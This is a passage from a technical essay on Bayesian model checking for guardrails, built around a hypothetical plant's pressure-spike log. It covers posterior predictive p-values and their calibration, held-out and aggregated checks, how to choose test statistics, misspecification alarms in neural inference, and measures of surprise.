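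This does not harm the check on the plant's spike count, because A and B have fixed spike rates and no weighting of the two fits five spikes. But if the designers replaced A and B with one hypothesis for every spike rate from 0 to 1, all equally probable beforehand, then after five spikes in 100 shifts the posterior would concentrate around a rate of 0.06. The probability of five or more spikes in a replicated log would then be 0.62.

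That seems reasonable because the true rate of 0.05 is now among the hypotheses, but this statistic could never trigger an alarm set to fire at p-values below 0.05. The posterior shifts to match whatever count is observed, so no count from 0 to 100 gives a p-value below one half. For example, 20 spikes would have given 0.56, and 50 would have given 0.53.

Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005) derive the same effect in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* for measurements with an unknown mean and a known spread. Their discrepancy is the squared distance between the sample mean and the hypothesised mean, measured in standard errors. A replicated sample mean typically lies about one standard error from the hypothesised mean that generated it. If the prior is flat, or there are many measurements, a hypothesised mean drawn from the posterior also typically lies about one standard error from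 the observed sample mean. The two squared distances then have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the larger, and the p-value tends to one half whatever the data.

For ten measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 5, the p-value is close to one half over a broad range of sample means. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the data can hardly shift the estimated mean, so the p-value is close to the classical one for a fixed mean. The check therefore loses most of its power when the model is most flexible.

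A calculation by Gelman and colleagues shows how large the loss can be. They fit a linear model with 200 adjustable parameters to 250 observations, and the best fit has a chi-squared discrepancy of 80. Under the classical test, the expected value is about 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so 80 is three standard deviations too high. The posterior check that scores each draw separately has the same expected value but a standard deviation of 30, so 80 is only one standard deviation above it, which is within the ordinary range.

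In another of their examples, a study scored 93 infants on movement, crying and fear. Gelman and colleagues included the hypothesis that these traits were unrelated as an example of a clearly inadequate model, but its p-value was 5.8 per cent. The statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman, commenting on the paper, found it very surprising that such a p-value should be typical of such a model, and asked how anyone was supposed to calibrate the results.

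### Removing or recalibrating the second use

Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, proposed two p-values intended to avoid the problem. The partial posterior predictive p-value removes the information in the statistic before using the rest of the data to weight the hypotheses:

$$P_{\text{partial}}(h)\propto\frac{P(h)\,P(D\mid h)}{P(T(D)\mid h)}.$$

The partial posterior predictive p-value weights each hypothesis by its prior probability and by how probable it makes the data given the test statistic. It then compares the observed statistic with values simulated using these weights. The conditional predictive p-value instead weights the hypotheses using a summary of the data. The recommended summary is the parameter value that makes the data most probable given the statistic. The two methods are equivalent in large samples.

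A small example shows how much the correction can help. Suppose we model readings as scattered around zero with an unknown spread, and use a flat prior on the logarithm of that spread. Four readings average 10, with a standard deviation of only 1 around their own average, so they clearly do not scatter around zero. But the ordinary posterior fits them with a spread of about 10, which gives a p-value of 0.12 for an average this far from zero. Even if the readings were much farther from zero, the p-value would never fall below 0.116. The partial posterior estimates the spread only from the differences between the readings, which gives a p-value of 0.0004.

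In 2000, Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura showed that, in large samples, posterior predictive p-values cluster around one half if the typical value of the statistic depends on the unknown parameters. P-values that plug in a single best estimate of the parameters have the same fault to a lesser degree. P-values based on discrepancies that depend on the hypothesis can also have this fault, even if the discrepancy's average under the true model is zero. Both of Bayarri and Berger's p-values become uniform as the sample grows.

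Calculating partial weights requires the probability of the statistic under each hypothesis. This is easy to compute for a spike count but may be very hard for a complicated function of data simulated by a neural network. The correction also cannot supply information that the data lack. When the plant's spike rate could take a range of values, only the spike count carries information about the rate, so removing it leaves the flat prior as the partial posterior. Five spikes then have a p-value of 0.95, because spike counts under that prior are typically far higher.

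Hjort and colleagues keep the ordinary posterior p-value and recalibrate it. They draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate a data set from it, and compute the posterior p-value the same way as for the real data. They repeat this many times, and the calibrated value is the fraction of simulated p-values no larger than the real one. This value is uniformly distributed if the data arise from the prior and the model.

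Hjort and colleagues apply their criticism to Simon Newcomb's 1882 measurements of the speed of light. Gelman and co-authors had checked the symmetry of the middle of the data, found a p-value of 0.26 from 200 simulations, and saw no sign of a problem. With a million simulations, Hjort and colleagues get 0.208. They argue that nobody can tell whether such a p-value is surprising without knowing which p-values the model usually produces.

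Hjort and colleagues' method needs a new posterior for every simulated data set, which could take a great deal of computation for a guardrail with a large neural sampler. The result also depends heavily on the prior, even where the ordinary posterior p-value hardly does. They consider this appropriate because they see the check as a test of the prior and the model together.

### Checking against data held back

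The most direct remedy is to fit the hypotheses to some of the data and check them against the rest. Statisticians have developed this idea under several names, including held-out, split and population predictive checks. A population check compares predictions with fresh data from the true source, although in practice held-back data are used instead. Dutta and Moran (2026) report in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* that checks against an independent held-out set are calibrated under standard regularity conditions.

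David Draper, another commentator on the 1996 paper, showed how much difference this can make. Gelman and colleagues had fitted death rates for people aged 35 to 64 who held a certain insurance policy, assuming that the rates rose with age. At age 63, only six of about 693 people had died. Draper divided the probability of the most likely number of deaths by the probability of the actual number. The ratio was about 9 to 1 when the fit used all the data, and rose to 27 to 1 when he left out the 63-year-olds and predicted their deaths from the other ages.

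Holding data back also weakens the test because it leaves less data for the check. Suppose the plant fits its hypotheses to the first 50 shifts and checks them against the last 50. If three of the five spikes fall in the second half, the p-value under A and B is about 1 in 53,000. If only two do, it is 1 in 840. Both are strong evidence, but much weaker than the 7 in 100 million from the full log. Splitting the log has no offsetting benefit for this statistic, because the spike rates under A and B are fixed.

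In reply to Draper, Gelman and colleagues pointed out that some data are hard to split sensibly. For example, it is not clear which part of a brain scan to use to test a model fitted to the rest. An AI system's records may also be hard to split if its earlier actions affected its later observations.

The aggregated posterior predictive check, which Dutta and Moran published in September 2026, is for models with a separate hidden variable for each observation. Such a model has a prior for the hidden variables and a rule that turns them into data. Instead of drawing hidden values from the prior, many image generators learn which values fit real data and draw from those. The distribution of these values, averaged over the data, is the aggregated posterior. If the prior is wrong, the aggregated posterior may differ from it and still generate realistic data.

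The aggregated check splits the data into three parts. It fits the rule on the first part and estimates the aggregated posterior from the second. It then generates replicated data from that posterior and compares them with the third part, which neither earlier step used.

Dutta and Moran tested this on probabilistic principal component analysis, a standard model. In their simulation, it explained ten measured quantities by two hidden variables plus noise. Their statistic was the average of all the measurements. They ran 500 trials, each with 5,000 observations to fit the model, 5,000 for the aggregated posterior and 1,000 for the check. When the hidden variables followed the assumed bell curve around zero, p-values were roughly uniform whether the replicated data came from the prior or the aggregated posterior. When the replicated data came from the hidden variables inferred for particular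 observations, the p-values were not uniform, even though the model was correct.

They then drew the hidden variables from two clusters, centred at (3, 3) and (−1, −1), with 70 per cent of draws from the first. The true average of each hidden variable was now 1.8 instead of zero, so data generated from the prior no longer resembled the held-out data. The aggregated check still gave roughly uniform p-values. In further experiments with variational autoencoders, a kind of neural network with hidden variables, drawing from the aggregated posterior produced better heavy-tailed and clustered data than drawing from a bell-shaped prior.

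Passing an aggregated check is therefore evidence for the re-estimated model, not for the original prior. Suppose the plant's model included a hidden state in which spikes were common but greatly underestimated how often that state occurred. The aggregated posterior might correct the frequency, and the check might pass. If the guardrail kept using the original prior to forecast harm, its estimates would still be too low.

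### The case for the uncorrected check

Andrew Gelman does not think posterior p-values need correction. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, an email exchange published on his blog, he describes a p-value as the probability, given the model and the data, that replicated data would be more extreme than the observed data. That probability is correct if the model is correct, whether or not the p-values would be uniform over many data sets. He also says he already knows that nearly all his models are false. He wants to see where a model's predictions differ from the data, and has no particular interest in a test that rejects a true model 5 per cent of the time.

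On this view, the p-values above one half for the plant's adjustable spike rate correctly describe the fit, because the fitted hypotheses do reproduce the number of spikes. Error Statistics' *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) reports Gelman's answer to the charge of using the data twice, which is that the statistic represents a dimension of the data that the model fits almost automatically. Anyone worried about another aspect of the data would need to check that aspect.

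The insurance example shows how such a description can help. The chi-squared discrepancy had a p-value of 6.3 per cent, just above the conventional limit. But the plots showed that the model mostly predicted too many deaths at the highest ages, and Gelman and colleagues suggested that the insurer had probably turned away some older people in poor health. By contrast, a model of American elections had a statistically clear misfit that was too small to matter for its purpose, measuring the advantage of incumbency. The party in office lost the seat in 12.6 per cent of elections, while 95 per cent of the simulations gave between 13.0 and 14.3 per cent.

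Greenland, an epidemiologist, replied that the calculation uses the data twice, first to build the predictive distribution and then to set where the tail begins. He compared this to testing a classifier on its training data. In one of Gelman's own examples, an observation of 500 was far out of line with the prior, yet the posterior check did not flag a problem. Gelman thought the posterior was fine for future inferences. Greenland would have suspected a recording error or another serious mistake, and would have wanted to know about the conflict before combining the observation with the prior. He suggested always reporting a prior check or a recalibrated one alongside the posterior check.

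Greenland's position suits guardrails better because a guardrail's alarm has to trigger a decision. A researcher can look at a plot and judge whether a misfit matters, but an automatic alarm needs a threshold, which is hard to choose without knowing which p-values to expect from a sound model. Blei notes the objection that posterior checks cannot support hard decisions such as rocket launches or drug approvals, and answers that they should not be used that way. Uncorrected checks tend to give few false alarms, but they achieve this partly by missing real failures. Gelman's account remains useful after an alarm, when engineers need to know what the hypotheses got wrong.

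### Rejecting a model without naming another

The plant's check discredits A and B without identifying a better hypothesis. Some Bayesians doubt that this is legitimate, because they hold that a small probability counts against a hypothesis only if some rival gives the data a higher probability. Several commentators on the 1996 paper raised versions of this objection.

Kass and Wasserman cited the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, who found it odd to reject a hypothesis for failing to predict results that had not occurred. A p-value counts such results because it includes everything more extreme than the observed result. At the plant, this makes little difference, because logs with exactly five spikes account for 98 per cent of the p-value and logs with six or more account for 2 per cent.

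Jeffreys also observed that at every point in the history of the law of gravitation, a modern significance test would have rejected all the available laws. Kass and Wasserman concluded that people will often go on using a flawed model until a better one appears. Steven Lewis and Adrian Raftery agreed, and would rarely reject a model without a replacement. They would use a failed check to develop a new model, then compare it with the old one by the ratio of the two models' normalising constants.

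Draper argued that the choice of statistic already implies an alternative. Gelman and colleagues looked at deaths at age 64 because they suspected the assumed pattern of death rates might fail there. Likewise, an engineer counts spikes because they might be more common than A and B predict. Bruce Hill added that a statistician free to pick any statistic could get almost any desired p-value, and so should consider only statistics relevant to some sensible alternative.

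Gelman and colleagues answered that a consumer can refuse a defective product even if it is the only one on sale, and that a consumer who buys it anyway would still want to know about the defects. They agreed that they had alternatives in mind when choosing their statistics. But an alternative such as "the rates do not always rise with age" is too vague to give the data a probability, so a Bayesian comparison cannot include it. "Spikes are more common than A and B predict" is also too vague, because it does not specify how much more common they are, and it contains no estimate of the harm from the high-load run. Rubin supported Gelman and colleagues by pointing out that scientists had to be able to measure the failings of Newton's theory before Einstein had supplied another.

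Box's division between estimation and criticism leads to the same conclusion, because his predictive check needs only the model under test. Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, who recommend predictive checks in their paper on the philosophy of Bayesian statistics, go further and assume that the model is false. They use a check to find out how the model fails, so that someone can improve or replace it, and the check does not have to decide between the model and a true rival. Gelman and colleagues also noted that Jeffreys himself once calculated a chi-squared value beyond the 2 per cent point and called it "enough to arouse suspicion", though he had no alternative hypothesis.

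A guardrail avoids part of the difficulty because it can refuse. The astronomers in Jeffreys's example needed some law to predict the planets' positions, but the plant does not have to make a high-load run. Even Hill, who thought p-values too crude for serious decisions, wrote that evidence of a serious defect in a space shuttle's model would justify delaying the launch. The plant can stop relying on A and B before anyone has thought of C, if its fallback is safe. If the fallback carries serious risks, somebody still has to compare it with the high-load run, and the only models for doing so are the two that failed the check.

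## Choosing what the check measures

A predictive check tests only the feature of the data that its statistic measures. At the plant, 85 of the 100 shifts ended steady. A count of 85 or fewer has a probability of 0.07 under A and 0.92 under B, so its posterior p-value is about 0.11. An engineer who checked only the steady shifts would raise no alarm, although the spike count from the same log has a p-value of 7 in 100 million. The count of warm shifts would fit even more closely, because there were ten and A predicts 9.9.

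The order of the shifts can matter as well as the totals. Suppose the ten warm shifts had come one after another. Every hypothesis treats the shifts as independent, so the spike count, the chi-squared discrepancy and even the likelihood depend only on the three totals and would not change. Yet under A, a run of ten warm shifts has a probability of less than one in 100 million. To detect the run, an engineer would need a statistic that uses the order, such as the length of the longest run of warm shifts.

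### What the fit can absorb

A feature is a weak test of hypotheses that it helped to choose. A and B differ only in how they divide the spike-free shifts between steady and warm. A has most of the posterior because it matches that division better, so it predictably passes a check on steady shifts. Reweighting A and B cannot account for the extra spikes, so the spike count is still a strong test.

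The same reasoning helps choose which statistics to check for standard models. Fitting a bell curve matches the mean and spread of the data, but a bell curve is always symmetric, so *Robust Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects via Randomization Distributions* (2025) uses skewness as its example of a natural check. A Poisson model of counts has one adjustable number, its mean, and its variance must equal that mean. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, suggest checking the ratio of variance to mean.

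A check should also cover the quantity that someone will act on, which for a guardrail is the probability of harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Latent Compliance Modeling in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) analyses trials in which some participants do not take up the treatment they were offered. Its checks compare the real and replicated data on the signal, the noise and the ratio between them, because these are relevant to the estimated treatment effect. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (Frazier and Wang, 2026) studies methods that measure uncertainty by simulating future observations from a predictive model. It shows that if the model omits relevant features of the data, the resulting intervals for a quantity of interest may almost never contain the true value, even in very simple problems.

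Harm often comes from rare events, which barely affect an average over all the data. A check is more likely to catch them if it measures the tails of the data, such as the highest pressure or the number of readings above a limit, or the prediction errors on the variables that matter for safety. Suppose the plant had 1,000 independent sensors, and a check added up their squared errors, each measured in standard deviations. Under a correct model, the total would average 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If one pressure sensor were five standard deviations from its prediction, the total would rise by only about 24, and the check would pass. A check on that sensor alone would give a p-value of about 6 in 10 million.

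Restricting a test to conditions close to those in which harm could occur can make it more sensitive still. Two spikes in 100 shifts give a p-value of about 1 in 216 under A and B. If both spikes fell among ten shifts run with reduced cooling, counting only those ten would give a p-value of about 1 in 22,000. The engineer would have to choose the restriction before seeing where the spikes fell.

### From harms to statistics

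Designers can find statistics by working backwards from harm. They list the ways in which harm could arise, write down the trace that each would leave in the data, and choose a statistic for each trace. For the plant's log, the list might begin like this:

| How harm could arise | Trace in the log | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure is less stable than anyone thought | More spikes | Number of spikes |
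| Heat builds up from shift to shift | Warm shifts cluster | Longest run of warm shifts |
| Heat sets off a pressure surge | Spikes follow warm shifts | Number of warm shifts followed directly by a spike |
| The plant is wearing out | Later shifts are worse | Spikes in the last 50 shifts minus spikes in the first 50 |

The designers then measure the power of each statistic, the probability that it raises an alarm when the suspected fault is real, by simulating data from a crude rival hypothesis. The rival does not have to be a believable theory of the plant, but it must include the fault and specify its size, for example that spikes are ten times as common as A and B predict.

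Running four tests gives four chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate among them. If the designers accept 5 per cent overall, each statistic gets 1.25 per cent, and the spike count raises an alarm at two spikes. If the tenfold rival were true, only 26 per cent of logs would raise that alarm, so passing this check is weak evidence that spikes are not ten times as common as A and B predict. If spikes occurred at C's true rate, fifty times what A and B predict, 96 per cent of logs would raise it. Extending the log to 300 shifts would increase the alarm rate under the tenfold rival to 58 per cent, even though the threshold would rise to three spikes.

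Measuring power also helps in choosing between statistics. Under one rival hypothesis, one warm shift in ten sets off a spike in the next shift. This adds only about one spike per 100 shifts, and a check that counts spikes would raise an alarm about 29 per cent of the time. A check that counts warm shifts followed by a spike has a power of about 63 per cent, because such pairs are so rare under A and B that a single one in the whole log has a p-value of 0.010, which is low enough to raise an alarm.

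Checking more statistics reduces power. With twenty statistics instead of four, the p-value threshold for each would be 0.25 per cent, and the spike count would need three spikes to raise an alarm. Its power would fall from 26 to 8 per cent against the tenfold rival and from 96 to 88 per cent against C. The five spikes in the actual log would still raise an alarm after a correction for about 700,000 statistics if the designers calculated the p-value directly. If they estimated it from a thousand simulated logs, the correction could cover only about 16 statistics.

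### Checking one model with another's data

Passing a check shows little if data from a quite different model would have passed it too. Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2022), in *The Posterior Predictive Null*, turn this into a test. They fit two models to the same data, simulate replicated data from each, and compute one model's statistic on both sets. If $M$ is the model under study, $R$ is the rival and $T_M$ is the statistic for $M$, the posterior predictive null check is

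$$\mathrm{PPN}=\mathrm{Div}\Big(P_M\big(T_M(D^{\text{rep}})\mid D\big)\,\Big\|\,P_R\big(T_M(D^{\text{rep}})\mid D\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{Div}$ measures the difference between two distributions. One choice is the KL divergence averaged over both directions. A value near zero means that data from the rival would pass the check for $M$.

In one demonstration, Moran and colleagues generated points from three clusters and fitted models with one, two, three and four clusters. All four models passed their own checks on held-out data, because a model with too few clusters can compensate by making its clusters wider. But data simulated from the one-cluster and two-cluster models failed the three-cluster model's check. Data simulated from the three-cluster model passed the four-cluster model's check, so a fourth cluster added nothing that the statistic could detect.

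Moran and colleagues also returned to the infant temperament study in which Kass and Wasserman had been surprised to see a clearly inadequate model pass. With 169 infants from two cohorts, the one-group model again passed its own check, but its simulated data failed the check for a two-group model. The divergence between the one-group and two-group models was 2.18, compared with 0.16 between the two-group and three-group models. They concluded that two groups were enough.

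When two models both pass their own checks, each model's data can be put through the other's check. If both sets of data pass, the chosen statistics do not distinguish the models. If neither passes, each model captures something the other misses. If only one model's data pass, Moran and colleagues prefer that model.

Applying this comparison to the plant's own hypotheses would reveal a weakness before any spike occurred. A and B give identical distributions for the spike count, so averaging over them does not protect against an error in the spike rate. The comparison can also rank statistics. Between A and C, the averaged divergence is 9.7 nats for the spike count and 1.2 nats for the number of steady shifts. In variant one, nobody has C to simulate from, but using the crude tenfold rival instead would also rank the spike count first.

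### Statistics learned by a neural network

Some data, such as images or long sensor records, are too complicated to summarise with hand-picked statistics. A neural network that performs the inference may already compress such data into a few numbers, which a check can use. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts et al., 2025) explains how such a network learns, using the example of a thrown ball. The network is trained on 1,000 simulated throws at different angles to predict the angle's probability distribution from the distance. It can then return a posterior for any new distance almost at once. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because one round of training serves all later uses.

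Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, added an alarm to this method. Their network first reduces each data set to a short list of summaries, and training pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard bell curve. The alarm then measures how far the summaries of real data lie from those of simulated data, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

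$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,y)].$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are summaries of simulated data sets, $y$ and $y'$ are summaries of real ones, and $k$ is a similarity score that falls with distance. The discrepancy is zero if the two groups of summaries have the same distribution. Schmitt and colleagues set the threshold by repeatedly calculating the discrepancy for data simulated from the model.

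Their simplest experiment shows how a learned statistic can miss a fault. The network estimated two means from 100 points in a plane, a task for which two summaries are sufficient. With two summaries, the discrepancy rose when the prior was wrong but not when the points had the wrong spread or the wrong kind of noise. Estimating the means does not require information about the spread, so the network did not need to keep it. With four summaries, the alarm detected all these faults, but the faults also degraded the estimates of the means more than they did with two.

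In an experiment on reaction times, one in ten responses were fast guesses, slow responses caused by mind-wandering, or a mixture of the two. The discrepancy rose in every case, most of all for fast guesses, which also distorted the posterior most. In another experiment, on tumour cells, three-quarters of the cells died, which the model did not allow for, and the alarm almost always detected this.

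Schmitt and colleagues also tested a model of the early COVID-19 pandemic in Germany. The real case numbers passed the check, and the team concluded that the model was well specified for that period. However, only one time series was available. In simulations, the check flagged a single series from a model without a stage for disease carriers only 63 per cent of the time, compared with close to 100 per cent when it had five series.

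In the last experiment, a network learned to infer handwriting styles from the digits 0 to 4 and was then shown 5 to 9. The discrepancy jumped from 0.02 to between 3.5 and 5.7, which was a clear alarm. But the size of the discrepancy did not reliably indicate the size of the error. The digit 9 had the highest discrepancy and the smallest error of the five new digits. Extreme styles of the familiar digits raised the discrepancy about 80-fold and the error about fourfold. When the network also received the digit's label, the discrepancy rose only sixfold, while the error rose sevenfold.

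### How neural estimators drift

Unfamiliar data can cause a second failure in these networks. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger et al., 2026) contrasts them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of sampling algorithms. If such an algorithm converges, it returns the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the assumed model, however poor the model is. A neural estimator is trained only on simulated data. When real data differ severely from the simulations, its output may depart from that posterior and reflect its training data and architecture instead. That output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

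Logs from A and B would almost never contain five spikes, so a network trained on them would have to extrapolate to produce a posterior for the real log, and it might give A and B almost any weights. The harm estimate would still be low, because neither hypothesis predicts much harm. In a guardrail whose hypotheses differed more in the harm they predict, this extrapolation could move the estimate much further.

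Drift also complicates a posterior predictive check, which simulates data from whatever posterior the network returns. Schmitt and colleagues warn that a posterior from a wrong model can look legitimate, which makes any check that relies on it less reliable. Comparing summaries avoids this problem because it happens before the posterior is computed. Kühmichel and colleagues recommend using at least twice as many summaries as unknown quantities, or even four times as many, and offer several outlier scores for spotting unusual data. They also describe training on simulations that include outliers, which makes the network more robust but somewhat less accurate.

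### Statistics proposed by a language model

CriticAL, a system by Li and colleagues, uses a language model to choose the statistics. The language model receives the program that defines the statistical model and a description of the data set, but not the measurements. It writes each proposed statistic as a short Python function. CriticAL runs the functions on the real data and on simulated data, calculates p-values, applies a Bonferroni correction and discards every statistic that is not significant. This screens out criticisms that sound convincing but have no support in the data.

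To test it, Li and colleagues invented a data set in which the radon level in a house depended on the floor and the local uranium level. They added two irrelevant columns, for county and soil, and fitted a model that left out the floor. Of twenty criticisms, five were significant at the 1 per cent level. Four correctly identified the variation in radon by floor. The fifth identified the model's error in the range of values, but not its cause. A language model that only compared predictions with data gave generic advice, and revisions based on it often added every available column.

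Li and colleagues also paired data sets with deliberately unsuitable models, such as a bell curve for data with heavy tails. At the same false-alarm rate, CriticAL found more of these faults than a method that used statistics chosen in advance. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model that is now far from the strongest available. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) applies predictive and calibration checks to statistical programs written by language models, and uses the results to detect and repair programs that run and return numbers but are statistically wrong.

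In the radon test, the missing cause was already a column in the data, and the language model only had to propose using it. The plant's log lists spikes, so a similar system would have a good chance of proposing a spike count. The task would be harder if nobody had recorded the relevant variable. A critic built from the same language model that wrote the guardrail's hypotheses might also miss what those hypotheses leave out.

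### If nobody imagined the harm

Designers may be able to choose useful statistics by imagining harms even when they have missed the hypothesis that explains them, because a symptom is usually easier to imagine than an explanation. The designers in variant one failed to think of C, but they had already made a spike one of the three outcomes they recorded. They could count spikes without a theory of why they occur or what they imply for a high-load run. They would be less likely to think of less obvious symptoms, such as a long run of warm shifts.

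General-purpose tests reduce the need for imagination. At the plant, both the chi-squared discrepancy and the log-likelihood reveal the misfit without singling out spikes.

These tests do well partly because the plant has only three outcomes. A questionnaire with twenty yes-or-no questions has about a million possible patterns of answers, most of which would never appear in an ordinary sample. According to *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests* (2026), a chi-squared test gains power if it uses only the averages and the relationships between pairs, which for this questionnaire would mean 20 averages and 190 pairs. But it may then miss a fault that appears only in combinations of three or more answers. The plant's 1,000 sensors present a similar choice. A sum of squared errors misses one sensor that is badly wrong, but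 it would detect an error of half a standard deviation in every sensor, which separate tests would usually miss.

Even a broad test cannot detect some departures from the model. *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* (2026) studies a test for a regression model of outcomes that are cut off at a limit. The test checks whether the errors vary with one weighted combination of the inputs. With 200 observations, it rejected the model 70.0 per cent of the time when the model omitted a moderate curve that depended on that combination, and 89.3 per cent when the curve was twice as strong. In theory, it has no power to detect a curve that depends on an unrelated input.

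*Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) reports a similar result for a test that compares a physical model's errors with a fixed set of patterns. The test generally detected larger errors more easily, but its detection rates differed between a local bump, a straight slope and two stepped profiles, even when the overall errors were similar in size. How well the patterns in the set matched the shape of the error helped explain the difference.

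For models in which treating one person can affect others, *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (2026) proves that no test can detect every departure from the model. It advises researchers to use prior knowledge to rule out some departures and to aim their tests at the rest. Researchers who cannot rule out any must accept that the model may be wrong. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), on machine learning in physics, also holds that no single diagnostic is enough, because each can catch failures that the others miss. But no combination of tests on past data can expose a rival hypothesis that would have produced the same data.

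Whether to add general-purpose tests therefore depends on how much power the targeted tests would lose. Suppose the plant's designers gave half of their 5 per cent false-alarm rate to general tests, leaving 0.625 per cent for each of the four statistics in their list. The spike count would still raise an alarm at two spikes and would lose no power. The count of warm shifts followed by a spike would need two such pairs to raise an alarm instead of one, and its power against the rival in which heat sets off surges would fall from 63 per cent to about a quarter. The designers would lose substantial power against a harm they had imagined, but without the general tests they would have no protection against misfits that their list omits.

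## Measuring surprise and detecting change in a stream of observations

A predictive check on the plant's log evaluates all 100 shifts together. By the time the log is that long, the guardrail may have approved many high-load runs, so it also needs a score it can recompute after every shift. Statisticians and neuroscientists have proposed many such scores, which they call measures of surprise. The measures give different results for the plant, and some rate a pressure spike as less surprising than an ordinary warm shift.

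### Shannon surprise

Shannon surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened:

$$S(x)=-\ln P(x).$$

Under A, a steady shift scores 0.11 nats, a warm shift 2.31 and a spike 6.91. B gives spikes the same probability as A, so a spike scores 6.91 under any average of the two.

Whether a score is high depends on the usual score. If a model is true, its Shannon surprise averages out at its entropy,

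$$H=-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x).$$

For A, steady shifts contribute 0.095 to this sum, warm shifts 0.229 and spikes 0.007, giving an expected value of 0.33 nats per shift. A spike scores 21 times that value. The whole log averages 0.67 nats per shift, about twice the expected value, which is the same gap as in Box's check of the normalising constant.

An alarm that ignored the entropy would go off for noise as well as for error. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. If the board has 1,000 equal cells, each throw scores 6.91 nats, the same as a spike under A. But nobody learns anything from the throw, because the model of the board is already perfect. The entropy is also 6.91, so the excess is zero. Residual information surprise instead subtracts the score of the most probable outcome. The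 result is also zero for every dart, and it is 6.80 for a spike under A. Wang and colleagues object that only an oracle would know the true probability of the most probable outcome. A guardrail can substitute the probability from its own hypotheses, but then this baseline, like the entropy, is only as good as those hypotheses.

An alarm that uses only the average surprise can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose that 94 of the 100 shifts had ended steady, four warm and two with a spike. Spikes would be twenty times as common as A predicts, but the shortage of warm shifts would offset their effect on the average surprise under A, which would be 0.330 nats, almost exactly A's entropy of 0.331. A separate count of spikes would still have a p-value of about 1 in 216 under A.

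### Bayesian surprise

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moves the posterior. Pierre Baldi introduced it in 2002 and developed it further with Laurent Itti. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, write it as the KL divergence between the posterior before the observation and the posterior after it:

$$S_{\text{Bayes}}(x)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(h\mid D)\,\big\|\,P(h\mid D,x)\big).$$

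They also show that, in an environment that does not change, this equals the average of the hypotheses' separate Shannon surprises minus the Shannon surprise of their combined prediction:

$$S_{\text{Bayes}}(x)=\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,\big(-\ln P(x\mid h)\big)-\big(-\ln P(x\mid D)\big).$$

The second form shows that Bayesian surprise is zero for any observation to which all the hypotheses give the same probability, however low. At the start of variant one, A and B each have a probability of 0.5. A warm shift scores 2.31 under A and 1.61 under B, an average of 1.964, while their combined prediction scores 1.904. The Bayesian surprise is the difference, 0.060 nats. For a steady shift it is 0.0017 nats. A spike scores 6.91 under A, B and their combination, so its Bayesian surprise is exactly zero and, as before, it leaves the posterior unchanged.

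Wang and colleagues write the divergence in the opposite direction, from the new posterior to the old one. This changes the warm shift's score to 0.057 and leaves the spike's score at zero.

Bayesian surprise would work if the guardrail also used C. In variant two with exact inference, a spike on the first shift raises the probability of C from 0.01 to 0.34, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.36 nats. With the faulty sampler, the surprise is again zero. Bayesian surprise responds to a spike only when the guardrail already has a hypothesis that explains spikes, and then updating can correct the posterior without an alarm.

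Bayesian surprise also shrinks as data accumulate, because each new observation changes a confident posterior less. In variant one, a warm shift scores 0.013 nats after 100 shifts and 0.00004 after 300. Wang and colleagues call such a posterior stubborn. Their example is the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. Observing one would barely change a physicist's beliefs about particle lifetimes, so its Bayesian surprise would be low even though the discovery was important.

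### What different definitions track

Modirshanechi and colleagues were studying how surprise affects the brain and found no agreement on what the word meant. They imagine someone who opens the curtains on a snowy street after a forecast of sunshine. That person might be surprised because the prediction was wrong or because the forecast now deserves less trust, and different formulas capture these two reactions. Their taxonomy sorts ten measures of surprise into four groups by what they quantify. Some measures have more than one version if the environment can change, which brings the total to 18 definitions.

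The table shows one measure from each group, applied to the plant's next shift after the 100 shifts in variant one, when A has a probability of 0.954.

| Measure | What it tracks | Steady | Warm | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise | Poor prediction | 0.11 | 2.27 | 6.91 |
| Bayes factor surprise | Change in the environment | 0.95 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | Conflict with a confident belief | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
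| Bayesian surprise | Change of belief | 0.0003 | 0.013 | 0 |

Bayes factor surprise is the probability of the observation under the original prior, divided by its probability under the current posterior. A ratio above one suggests that the environment has changed and that returning to the prior would help. Confidence-corrected surprise compares the current posterior with the one obtained by updating a flat prior on the latest observation alone. A spike would leave that second posterior evenly split between A and B, so the score of 0.51 reflects only the guardrail's confidence in A and would be the same if nothing had happened.

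Only Shannon surprise ranks the spike highest. The other three scores depend on how an observation bears on the choice between A and B, and a spike has no bearing on it. The problem is the plant's prior, not the formulas. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that Shannon surprise and Bayes factor surprise rank all observations in the same order if the prior predicts every outcome with equal probability. If the prior gave each of the plant's three outcomes a probability of one third, a spike would have a Bayes factor of 333. The plant's prior contains only A and B, so it already gives a spike a probability of one in a thousand.

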